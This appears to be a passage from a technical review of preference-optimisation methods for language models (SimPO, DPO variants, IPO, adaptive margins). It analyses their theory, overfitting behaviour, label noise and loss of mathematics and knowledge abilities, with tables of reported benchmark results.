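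A uniform reference model, one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, never produces a positive constant margin like SimPO's γ. This leaves a gap in the theory behind the method, because Wu and colleagues claim that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference and that γ is the resulting reference margin. Under such a reference, an answer's log-probability depends on its length. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and β = 0.1, the margin is about −115 for a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. Dividing by length removes that dependence but makes the margin exactly zero. Wu and colleagues' second result, a bound linking α-DPO to a version of SimPO that trains on fresh answers, holds only approximately and for small α.

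The method has one clear advantage over raising γ. A larger γ lowers the log-probability of the chosen answers, while changing α left it almost unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference model also stayed at or slightly below SimPO's. However, the method adds a third setting to tune and, unlike SimPO, needs a reference model. The best α also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose steadily with α, but Arena-Hard scores, corrected for style, rose and then fell.

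### γ-PO: less margin for ambiguous pairs

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of unreliable preference labels. In the paper's example, someone asks how to relieve stress at work. A preference for weekend hiking over stretching at the desk could easily be reversed, but a preference for hiking over getting drunk could not. The paper's method, γ-PO, lowers the target margin for ambiguous pairs like the first and raises it for clear ones like the second.

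The method measures a pair's ambiguity by the policy's own reward difference. For each batch, it sets the margins that minimise the loss plus a penalty of strength τ for unequal margins. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the reward difference is small or negative, so those pairs get margins below the starting value of γ and clear pairs get margins above it. The margin rises with the reward difference along an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. The method works with either the DPO or the SimPO loss and adds less than 1% to the training time.

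This rule treats all small reward differences alike, though they can have different causes. The two answers may be about equally good, the label may be wrong, or the policy may not yet have learned a real distinction. In the last case, the rule weakens the training signal where the policy has the most to learn.

Sun and colleagues relate γ-PO to label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong. Both smoothing and lowering a margin can shrink a pair's gradient, but their formula for ε does not support the comparison. For a pair that the policy ranks correctly, a lowered margin gives a negative ε, which cannot be an error rate. The formula also assumes that the change in margin is small compared with the reward difference, which fails for ambiguous pairs. Smoothing also reverses the gradient once the reward difference is large enough, which a lower margin never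 does.

The headline gain of 4.4% is relative. In points, the changes over SimPO were:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: with γ-PO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

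On AlpacaEval 2, three of the four gains are only about as large as the standard error of a single score. The gains on Arena-Hard are larger and more consistent. For Qwen, label smoothing with one fixed ε raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.8, so the per-pair margins added almost nothing there. Applying γ-PO to DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.0 to 2.8 points, more than a fixed margin did.

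Sun and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random and retrained Mistral-Instruct. With 20% flipped, SimPO fell from 29.3 to 24.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and γ-PO fell from 31.2 to 25.9. γ-PO still scored higher but lost slightly more, so the adaptive margin did not make training less sensitive to noise on this benchmark. It did on Arena-Hard, where γ-PO fell 1.0 point and SimPO fell 2.0. The penalty strength τ, like α, has to be tuned, and Gemma's scores on both benchmarks peaked when τ was about 20.

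### DPO-PoP: margins from stronger and weaker preferences

Both α-DPO and γ-PO derive the margin from the policy in training, so a policy that misjudges a pair also sets the wrong margin for it. The alternative is to ask annotators how strong their preference is, and Llama 2's developers used such ratings to set the margins when they trained reward models. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses outside judgements, but to vary β. Other language models rate each pair in advance. The method beat tuned DPO on two of four models, on one of them by only 0.1 points.

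Chittepu and colleagues argue that people give such ratings inconsistently, even when they agree on which answer is better. They ask for a comparison instead: of two preferences, which is stronger? If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then the reward difference between A and B should exceed the one between C and D. Their loss, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preferences"), uses the weaker pair's reward difference as the margin for the stronger pair:

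−log σ( reward difference of the stronger pair − reward difference of the weaker pair )

No gradient flows through the second term, because the policy could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Early versions were unstable, so the final method computes this term with a slowly updated copy of the policy and clips it to between zero and a fixed maximum.

The results depend on how the comparisons are chosen. Iterative sampling matches every pair with two weaker ones, so all pairs count equally. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time and uses the stronger one as the training example, so strong preferences appear more often and the very weakest hardly appear at all. In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's scores to determine which preference was stronger. The last column shows how often UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scored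 the answers higher than those from ordinary DPO.

| Loss (Llama-3.2-3B) | Accuracy on test pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | UltraRM win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 11.7 | – |
| DPO, fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 11.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, margin equal to the score difference | 71.9 | 12.4 | 61.3 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0 | 12.3 | 57.8 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 14.2 | 62.4 |

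Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over DPO but improved the answers less than random sampling, which did not raise accuracy at all. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version classified more of the weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones. They suspect it overfits to weak and noisy comparisons. SimPO showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and answer quality when γ was too large.

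Random sampling changes both the margins and the mix of training pairs, so either could explain its better answers. Chittepu and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its score difference, which emphasises strong preferences without adding a margin. The resulting model scored 11.0 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below ordinary DPO. Emphasising strong preferences therefore seems not to be enough on its own, although random sampling weights the pairs differently.

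In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, and the training set had only 5,000 pairs. DPO-PoP with random sampling scored 11.1 on AlpacaEval 2, against 7.7 for DPO and 10.4 for margins taken from the scores. The lead over the score-based margins is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1 point in each result. DPO-PoP had a clearer advantage under UltraRM, with win rates of 62.2% and 56.9% over DPO, but UltraRM's judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of a sample of comparisons. For a dataset that already has usable scores, the extra round of annotation may not be worth the cost.

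## How the losses overfit the training pairs

In the DPO-PoP experiments, the version that ranked 80% of test pairs correctly improved the answers less than the version that ranked 71% correctly. A policy can keep getting better at ranking its preference pairs after its answers have stopped improving, partly because of the shape of the loss.

### A loss with no minimum

Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with one fixed label. On such a pair, both the DPO and SimPO losses keep decreasing as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, even after it exceeds SimPO's target.

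Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out how fast the reward difference Δ grows if training follows the gradient smoothly on a single pair. The growth rate is proportional to the gradient weight σ(−Δ), which gives, for a pair that starts at zero,

e^Δ + Δ − 1 = t

where t is training time, in units that absorb β and the learning rate. With a target margin the same steps give

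e^(Δ − γ) + Δ − e^(−γ) = t

| Reward difference | Time to reach it, γ = 0 | Time to reach it, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 58 | 16 |
| 6 | 408 | 96 |
| 8 | 2,988 | 673 |

The growth in the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses slows sharply but never stops. A target margin of 1.5 makes the policy reach a large difference in about a quarter of the time it would take without a margin. Varying the margin from pair to pair doesn't stop the growth either. Xu and colleagues point out that Llama 2's margins shift the loss curve without giving it a minimum.

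### Why β stops restraining DPO

DPO's β comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a case in which the penalty has no effect on the final policy. They started from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises

average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

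Here y is an answer from the policy, y′ is an answer from a fixed comparison policy, Ψ is an increasing function, and τ corresponds to β. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO.

The reward, log(q/(1 − q)), is 0.4 when the win rate q is 0.6, 2.2 when q is 0.9, 6.9 when q is 0.999, and infinite when q is 1. An answer that has won its only comparison has an observed win rate of 1, even if just 60% of annotators would have chosen it. No finite KL penalty can outweigh an infinite reward, so the best policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the same flaw, in which DPO ignores the KL term when preferences are deterministic.

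RLHF has some protection against overfitting because its separate reward model normally gives both answers in a pair finite scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the argument that DPO loses a source of regularisation by removing the learned reward model.

The argument concerns where training would end if it ran forever. In a run of ordinary length, β still strongly affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 experiments that the final KL divergence clearly depended on β. Conflicting labels on similar pairs also weaken the argument because they bring the observed win rate below 1, so the argument is strongest for pairs that are unlike any others in the dataset.

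### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy was to set Ψ(q) = q, so that the reward for winning can never exceed 1. They called the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Suppose that the comparison policy writes two answers equally often, and that the first always beats the second. Against a random answer from that policy, the first wins 75% of the time (counting a comparison with itself as a half) and the second 25%. The difference is 1/2. As in RLHF, the best policy's log-probability gap exceeds the reference model's by the reward difference divided by the penalty weight, which here is 1/(2τ). The IPO loss trains towards that value directly:

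L_IPO = ( G_θ − G_ref − 1/(2τ) )²

G_θ and G_ref are the log-probability gaps of the policy and the reference model. The table compares the push on a pair under IPO (τ = 0.1, target 5) and DPO (β = 0.1), each relative to its value at the start of training.

| Increase in the gap since the start | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1.0 |
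| 40 | 0.04 | −7.0 |

When the gap exceeds the target, IPO pushes it back, and the push grows with the overshoot. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO can overfit where IPO does not, using a synthetic bandit problem with a small set of actions and no text.

### How the chosen answer loses probability

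Both losses depend only on the difference between two answers, so the gap can widen while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO or IPO step that widens the gap moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, and the log-probabilities then change in proportion to:

chosen answer: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

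rejected answer: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

gap: ‖g_w − g_l‖²

The gap never shrinks, but the chosen answer loses probability if g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². Xu and colleagues give this condition as a limit on their own analysis. It requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and their cosine is 0.7, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.4 and the rejected answer's by −2.6, so the gap widens by 2.2. Similar gradients are likely when two answers share much of their wording. Improbable tokens also tend to have larger gradients, so the condition probably becomes easier to meet as training makes the rejected answer less probable.

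Both answers in a pair can lose probability without changing DPO's or IPO's loss, as long as the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. The lost probability can go to a text outside the data, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. The training data contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence, as in SFT, and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss. Under all three losses, both sequences in the pair lost probability during preference training, and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share of it. IPO's finite target limits the gap between the two answers in a pair but does not constrain the probability of other answers. *Preference as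 Reward* argues more generally that neither DPO nor IPO applies the KL penalty properly, because the preference data do not cover the same answers as the reference model.

The chosen answers' log-probability can fall even when training is going well. If a developer first fine-tunes the reference model on the chosen answers, those answers roughly resemble samples from that model. The average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the reference model's own samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and is negative whenever the two models differ. Almost any useful change to the policy therefore lowers the average for the chosen answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as this average fell on held-out data, then got worse once it had fallen too far. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues of an extreme case, in which DPO's implicit rewards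 head towards infinity and even the preferred answers end up with almost no probability.

### IPO degrades too

IPO limits reward differences but does not eliminate overfitting, so unlimited differences can't be the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

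All three losses showed the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had found in RLHF. IPO overoptimised least. It stayed closer to the reference model than the other two losses at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its quality began to decline almost immediately under every loss.

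The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these results. It has the form

quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in quality more than they support this exact formula.

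IPO's finite target can be very large, which probably explains part of its decline. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues used, the target gap is 1/β, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 10 to 100. In the toy problem, probability moved to unseen sequences under IPO too, which suggests a second cause. This shift may affect larger models less because they generalise better from the training pairs.

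Length was one of the shortcuts the models learned. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward, and found a much stronger relationship in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. But a version of DPO with a length penalty also overoptimised, possibly even more, so length cannot be the only cause.

### Testing the target margin on Pythia

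Rafailov and colleagues did not test SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün tested it on the same summarisation task with several target margins, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They deliberately chose a weak model and an easy task because they expected overoptimisation to appear more readily there than in the SimPO paper's chat experiments.

| Learning rate | Values of γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | Every run overoptimised, and a larger γ made it worse |
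| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Much better results, with some benefit from a suitable margin |

The higher learning rate works well for DPO on this task, but under SimPO the log-probabilities of the answers fell to extremely low values. This agrees with the formulas above, since a margin makes the reward difference grow faster and a higher learning rate makes each step longer. At the lower rate the policy changes less, so a margin can strengthen the training signal before the log-probabilities become extreme.

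Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a fixed margin ignores how hard each pair is. They suggest that a reference model adapts the margin, making it smaller for easy pairs and larger for hard ones. The DPO loss does the opposite, because the reference margin lowers the target for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the reference model protects DPO here, it may be because the policy doesn't have to be distorted to fit pairs it cannot learn properly.

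The fixed margin cannot be the main cause, because SimPO also overoptimised at the higher learning rate with γ = 0. The learning rate and the lack of a reference model are better candidates. However, Çağatan and Akgün note that one published SimPO setting for Llama 3 has a higher learning rate than the DPO setting, so the learning rate does not give a general rule.

The experiment covers one small model and one task, with a single run per setting and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The sweep shows that a conclusion about γ can reverse when the learning rate changes. No run used γ = 2 at the lower rate, so how large a margin that rate can tolerate is unknown.

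### How far the gaps grow in practice

Xu and colleagues measured log-probability gaps, mostly on Qwen3-8B. They trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They used β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO, which sets IPO's target at 5. The table gives the final gaps with clean labels and with 10% of the labels flipped.

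| Task | Training examples | DPO | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 11,600 | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,000 | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 374 | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AIME (hard competition problems) | 30 | 15 | 8.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The contrast also appeared in six other models from five families, where DPO's gap ranged from 204 to 629 and IPO's from 0.5 to 7.2. DPO's gap also varied widely with the random seed. Four runs that differed only in seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, while IPO's gaps in the matching runs were between 4.9 and 7.1.

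These results support the claim that the gap grows without limit better than they support the slow growth rate in the theory. With β = 0.1, a gap of 465 is a reward difference of around 46, if the reference model's gap is small by comparison. Reaching that difference would take about e^46 units of time under the formula for a single pair. The pair's own gradient becomes negligible long before then, so most of the growth must come from the Adam optimiser, which scales up small gradients, and from updates on other pairs. Xu and colleagues accept that Adam changes the rate and claim only that the growth has no limit.

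On AIME, the gap reached only 15, even though the model saw each of the 30 examples hundreds of times over 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's near-zero success rate on these problems. However, the loss on a fixed pair does not depend on whether the model can solve the problem, so their theory does not explain the small gap.

IPO's gaps were bounded but often ended well below the target. On MATH the final gap was 0.4 against a target of 5, so IPO may have avoided overfitting there by learning very little.

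In this paper, Xu and colleagues use γ differently, as the weight on the rejected answer's log-ratio in a modified DPO loss. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and γ = 0 removes the rejected answer. (They write SimPO's target margin as μ, which in their formula corresponds to SimPO's ratio γ/β.) On held-out MATH pairs, the model gave the correct solution the higher probability 66.5% of the time with γ = 0 and 99.5% with γ = 0.25. This result supports lowering the probability of rejected answers, but it isn't evidence about target margins.

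### What label noise does

Flipping a tenth of the labels cut DPO's gap on MATH from 465 to 44. The theory predicts a large drop, because when a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average DPO loss is lowest at a reward difference of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for 10% noise. For IPO, noise only moves the existing target from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), or from 5 to 4 in this case.

DPO's limit follows from its gradient weights. Suppose the policy has learned a general distinction so well that correctly labelled pairs have a reward difference of 4 and flipped pairs −4. Each correct pair has a weight of 0.018 and each flipped pair 0.982. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the flipped pairs make up 86% of the total weight. Their gradients shrink the size of the reward difference to 2.2, where the two groups have equal total weight.

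This balance lasts only as long as the model treats correct and flipped pairs alike. With enough capacity and enough passes over the data, a model can memorise individual flipped pairs, and the reward difference on each can then grow without limit in the wrong direction. The MATH run lasted only about one pass, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them. SimPO balances at a higher reward difference, 3.6 with γ = 1.5, which overstates a 90% majority by the same amount as in the calibration derivation.

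In shorter runs on 500 MATH problems, DPO's gap ended at 1,041 with clean labels and at 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. The formula predicts 29, 22 and 14 for the noisy runs. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a scale factor of 4.4 to the clean run, which raises the predictions to 130, 97 and 61. These fit the measured gaps well, but the factor was about 1.9 on the full dataset, so the theory cannot predict the size of the gap in advance. The fall from 1,041 to 114 is also less striking because one clean run in the seed test reached only 152.

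A model trained on noisy labels can have a smaller gap and still perform worse. When Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by almost 5 points.

### Whether limiting the gap improves the model

A developer can create the same kind of limit with clean data through label smoothing, with an assumed error rate of ε:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(z) − ε · log σ(−z)

where z is the value inside the sigmoid in the original loss. Any ε above zero gives this loss a finite minimum. Xu and colleagues added smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO and compared it with eight other methods on IFEval, a benchmark that checks by program whether an answer follows explicit instructions. The table covers six of the nine methods, and the scores are averages over five seeds for the preference losses.

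| Method | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with smoothing | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

IPO and smoothed DPO both discourage large gaps between preferred and rejected responses, yet they scored lower than ordinary DPO on all three models, and IPO was no better than supervised fine-tuning on two of them. This suggests that large gaps were not holding the models back. SimPO did better than DPO although it moved much further from the starting model. In a run on 500 MATH problems, SimPO's divergence from that model grew 214-fold, while DPO's grew 2.6-fold.

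Smoothing appeared to help SimPO, most clearly on Ministral, but probably not by stopping the gap at a finite value. With the settings used (β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05), the loss is lowest at an average gap of about 30 per token, which no realistic run reaches because the typical chosen token would have to be about 10 trillion times as probable as the typical rejected one. In a separate sweep on UltraFeedback, the final gap fell from 1,605 to 341 as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, while accuracy on preference pairs stayed between 49% and 52%. Some of the improvement could also come from a difference in target margin between the smoothed and SimPO runs, since Xu and colleagues list μ = 0.5 for one and 1.0 for the other.

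Limits on the gap look more useful in long training runs. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that a model answers wrongly with an average token probability of at least 0.95. A filter based on the model's confidence will miss these errors. They trained Mistral-7B for several passes over the data using DPO with a ceiling on margin growth, which they set according to the model's entropy. Across 22,267 questions, the ceiling reduced confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850 errors, while performance on their general reasoning tests held steady.

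They describe the ceiling as inactive during standard training, so it helps only when training is extended. Their larger headline figure, a 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors after post-training, compares base models with finished chat models. That increase includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and chat formatting, so it cannot be attributed to preference losses alone.

### Signals to watch during training

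The training loss and the reward difference, which training software usually displays, are poor warnings of overfitting because they keep improving while the policy overfits. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between reward accuracy and summary quality for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, they found none among models of the same size; the weak relationship across sizes came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. Training loss was no more informative than reward accuracy. Xu and colleagues likewise report a correlation of only about 0.13 between the log-probability gap and accuracy on AIME.

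The log-probability of the chosen answers is more informative, particularly on held-out pairs. A moderate fall is normal, as expected from the KL argument, but a fall that speeds up or goes far beyond that of earlier successful runs is a useful warning. Çağatan and Akgün saw extreme falls in their overoptimised SimPO runs. Tracking the log-probability on the training pairs takes almost no extra computation, because both losses already use it.

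Measuring the KL divergence from the starting model on answers that the policy writes can reveal changes that don't show up on the dataset's own answers, but no single threshold works for every model. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models online with an entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed at a divergence where the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not. They also found that the divergence between consecutive versions of the policy kept rising in the entropy-bonus runs, including some that looked healthy early on, but stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty. This makes it a promising early signal, though the evidence comes from online reinforcement learning and not from DPO or SimPO on fixed pairs.

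Answer length is another easy check. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving.

The most direct test is to sample responses from saved checkpoints on a fixed set of held-out prompts and judge them. For a loosely constrained run, checking only at the end of each pass is too late. The best summaries in the 2024 experiments came within the first quarter of the first pass, so a developer needs several checkpoints in that quarter.

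## What happens on data unlike the training pairs

Held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the training prompts, so testing a model on them can miss damage to its other abilities. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models trained with SimPO, users reported lower scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

### Mathematics and general knowledge

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates. They tested each model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions covering many academic subjects (MMLU).

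| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model had two-thirds of the final chat gain and had lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the learning rate raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. This comparison varies only the learning rate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the target margin γ.

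Gemma-2-9B did not show the same forgetting, so a high learning rate is not enough to cause it on its own. SimPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to between 71.0 and 72.4 at three learning rates, the highest again being 1 × 10⁻⁶. Its GSM8K score never fell below the starting 87.4, and its MMLU score fell by at most 1.2 points. DPO did not lower the GSM8K score either, which was 88.5 after training. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models but do not identify it.

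The size of the loss also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. The scores above come from prompts without them. With five examples, what appears to be the same released Llama model scored 66.5 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 before SimPO. The model had evidently kept most of its knowledge, and SimPO had probably changed how it responds to questions without examples. Much of the loss in mathematics remained even with examples. GSM8K scores fell by 21 points without them and by 13 with them.

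DPO also lowers GSM8K scores. This table uses the test with five examples, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

| Model | SimPO's γ | SimPO's learning rate | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
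| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | 3.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 |

On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO lost 19 points, slightly more than SimPO, even though DPO uses a reference model and has no target margin. This kind of forgetting can therefore happen without removing the reference model or adding a margin. But SimPO lost 5 points more than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points more on Llama-3-Base.

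Other abilities improved. Llama-3-Base's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to 53.5 with DPO and to 59.5 with SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. They list several possible causes for the decline in mathematics, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch in chat templates. They also cite earlier work on pairs in which a single token decides whether a solution is correct, such as 2 + 2 = 4 against 2 + 2 = 5. Training on answers this similar can easily lower the probability of both. How much of the decline this explains depends on how many such pairs UltraFeedback contains.

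### Adding a supervised loss

Several losses that include a supervised term on the chosen answer kept most of their mathematics. On Llama-3-Instruct, ORPO scored 64.6 on GSM8K and contrastive preference optimisation 67.4. Meng and colleagues tried the same addition with SimPO on the later version of that model:

L = L_SimPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

The new term pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability regardless of what happens to the rejected one, so it penalises the policy for making both less probable. Here the model itself wrote the chosen answers, so the term also favours text the model already tends to produce.

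The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4, well below DPO's 48.2 on the same data. A smaller λ might reduce the AlpacaEval 2 score less, but the comparison includes only one version.

A lower learning rate looks like the better remedy for this model. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO without the supervised term scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and kept nearly all of its GSM8K score. The evidence is indirect because the two remedies were tested on different versions of GSM8K.

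### Training in one domain and testing in another

GSM8K is very different from chat data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied smaller shifts in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries. They also tested shifts from engineering to cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence.

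The study compared DPO with two other offline losses, KTO and ORPO, and two forms of reinforcement learning, but not with SimPO. ORPO also works without a reference model, but it has a supervised term and no target margin, so we can't infer SimPO's results from ORPO's.

How developers adapted the model to the new domain often mattered more than their choice of loss. For news summaries, the best result came from a Llama model adapted by supervised fine-tuning alone, on summaries written by a larger model. A judge preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 83.4% of the time. OLMo trained with DPO reached 72.3% when its pairs came from the same larger model, higher than every method that used no synthetic data.

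The DPO result partly reflects how Karouzos and colleagues built the pairs. They used the larger model's summary as the chosen answer and the dataset's human-written summary as the rejected one. The judge then compared the trained model's summaries with human-written ones from the same dataset, the same kind of text that DPO had used as rejected answers. Training on synthetic data also made the summaries less varied. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each article, models trained on it tended to repeat themselves.

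These results make the supervised stage an important control. If DPO and SimPO start from models that have seen different amounts of the target domain, their scores on that domain are weak evidence about the losses.

### Answers outside the dataset

The loss on a training pair depends on the probabilities of its two answers. Training on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't directly penalize any other text. The probability of other text changes only because all texts share the model's parameters and because probabilities must sum to one.

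DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the chosen and rejected answers, so training doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on other prompts or answers.

The policy assigns almost all of its probability to texts that no annotator compared, and training is useful only because what the model learns from the pairs carries over to those texts.

Harmful changes can also carry over. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell sharply after DPO, on test prompts as well as on the training data. The fall on test prompts shows that the policy moved probability to other answers, but not whether those answers are worse.

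### Online training without a reference model

In online training, a reward model scores whatever the policy writes, so the policy can profit from drifting to unusual text. Çağatan and Akgün used this setting to compare a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. With the KL penalty, the training reward was

r(x, y) − β ( log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) )

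and with the entropy bonus it was

r(x, y) − (β / |y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

The entropy version is the online counterpart of SimPO's reference-free part, without the target margin.

Suppose the policy has drifted to a strange 40-token summary, with a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −200 under the reference model. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 8 from the reward, and the entropy bonus adds 0.05. The bonus does not depend on where the policy started, so it cannot return the policy to that starting point.

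| Model | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable at 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable at 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and at 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable at 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six sizes of entropy bonus and never beat the SFT model. In the stable runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, a bonus of zero worked about as well, so the low learning rate must have provided the stability. Çağatan and Akgün also limited the size of each update by cutting the clipping range from the usual 0.2 to 0.0001, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised.

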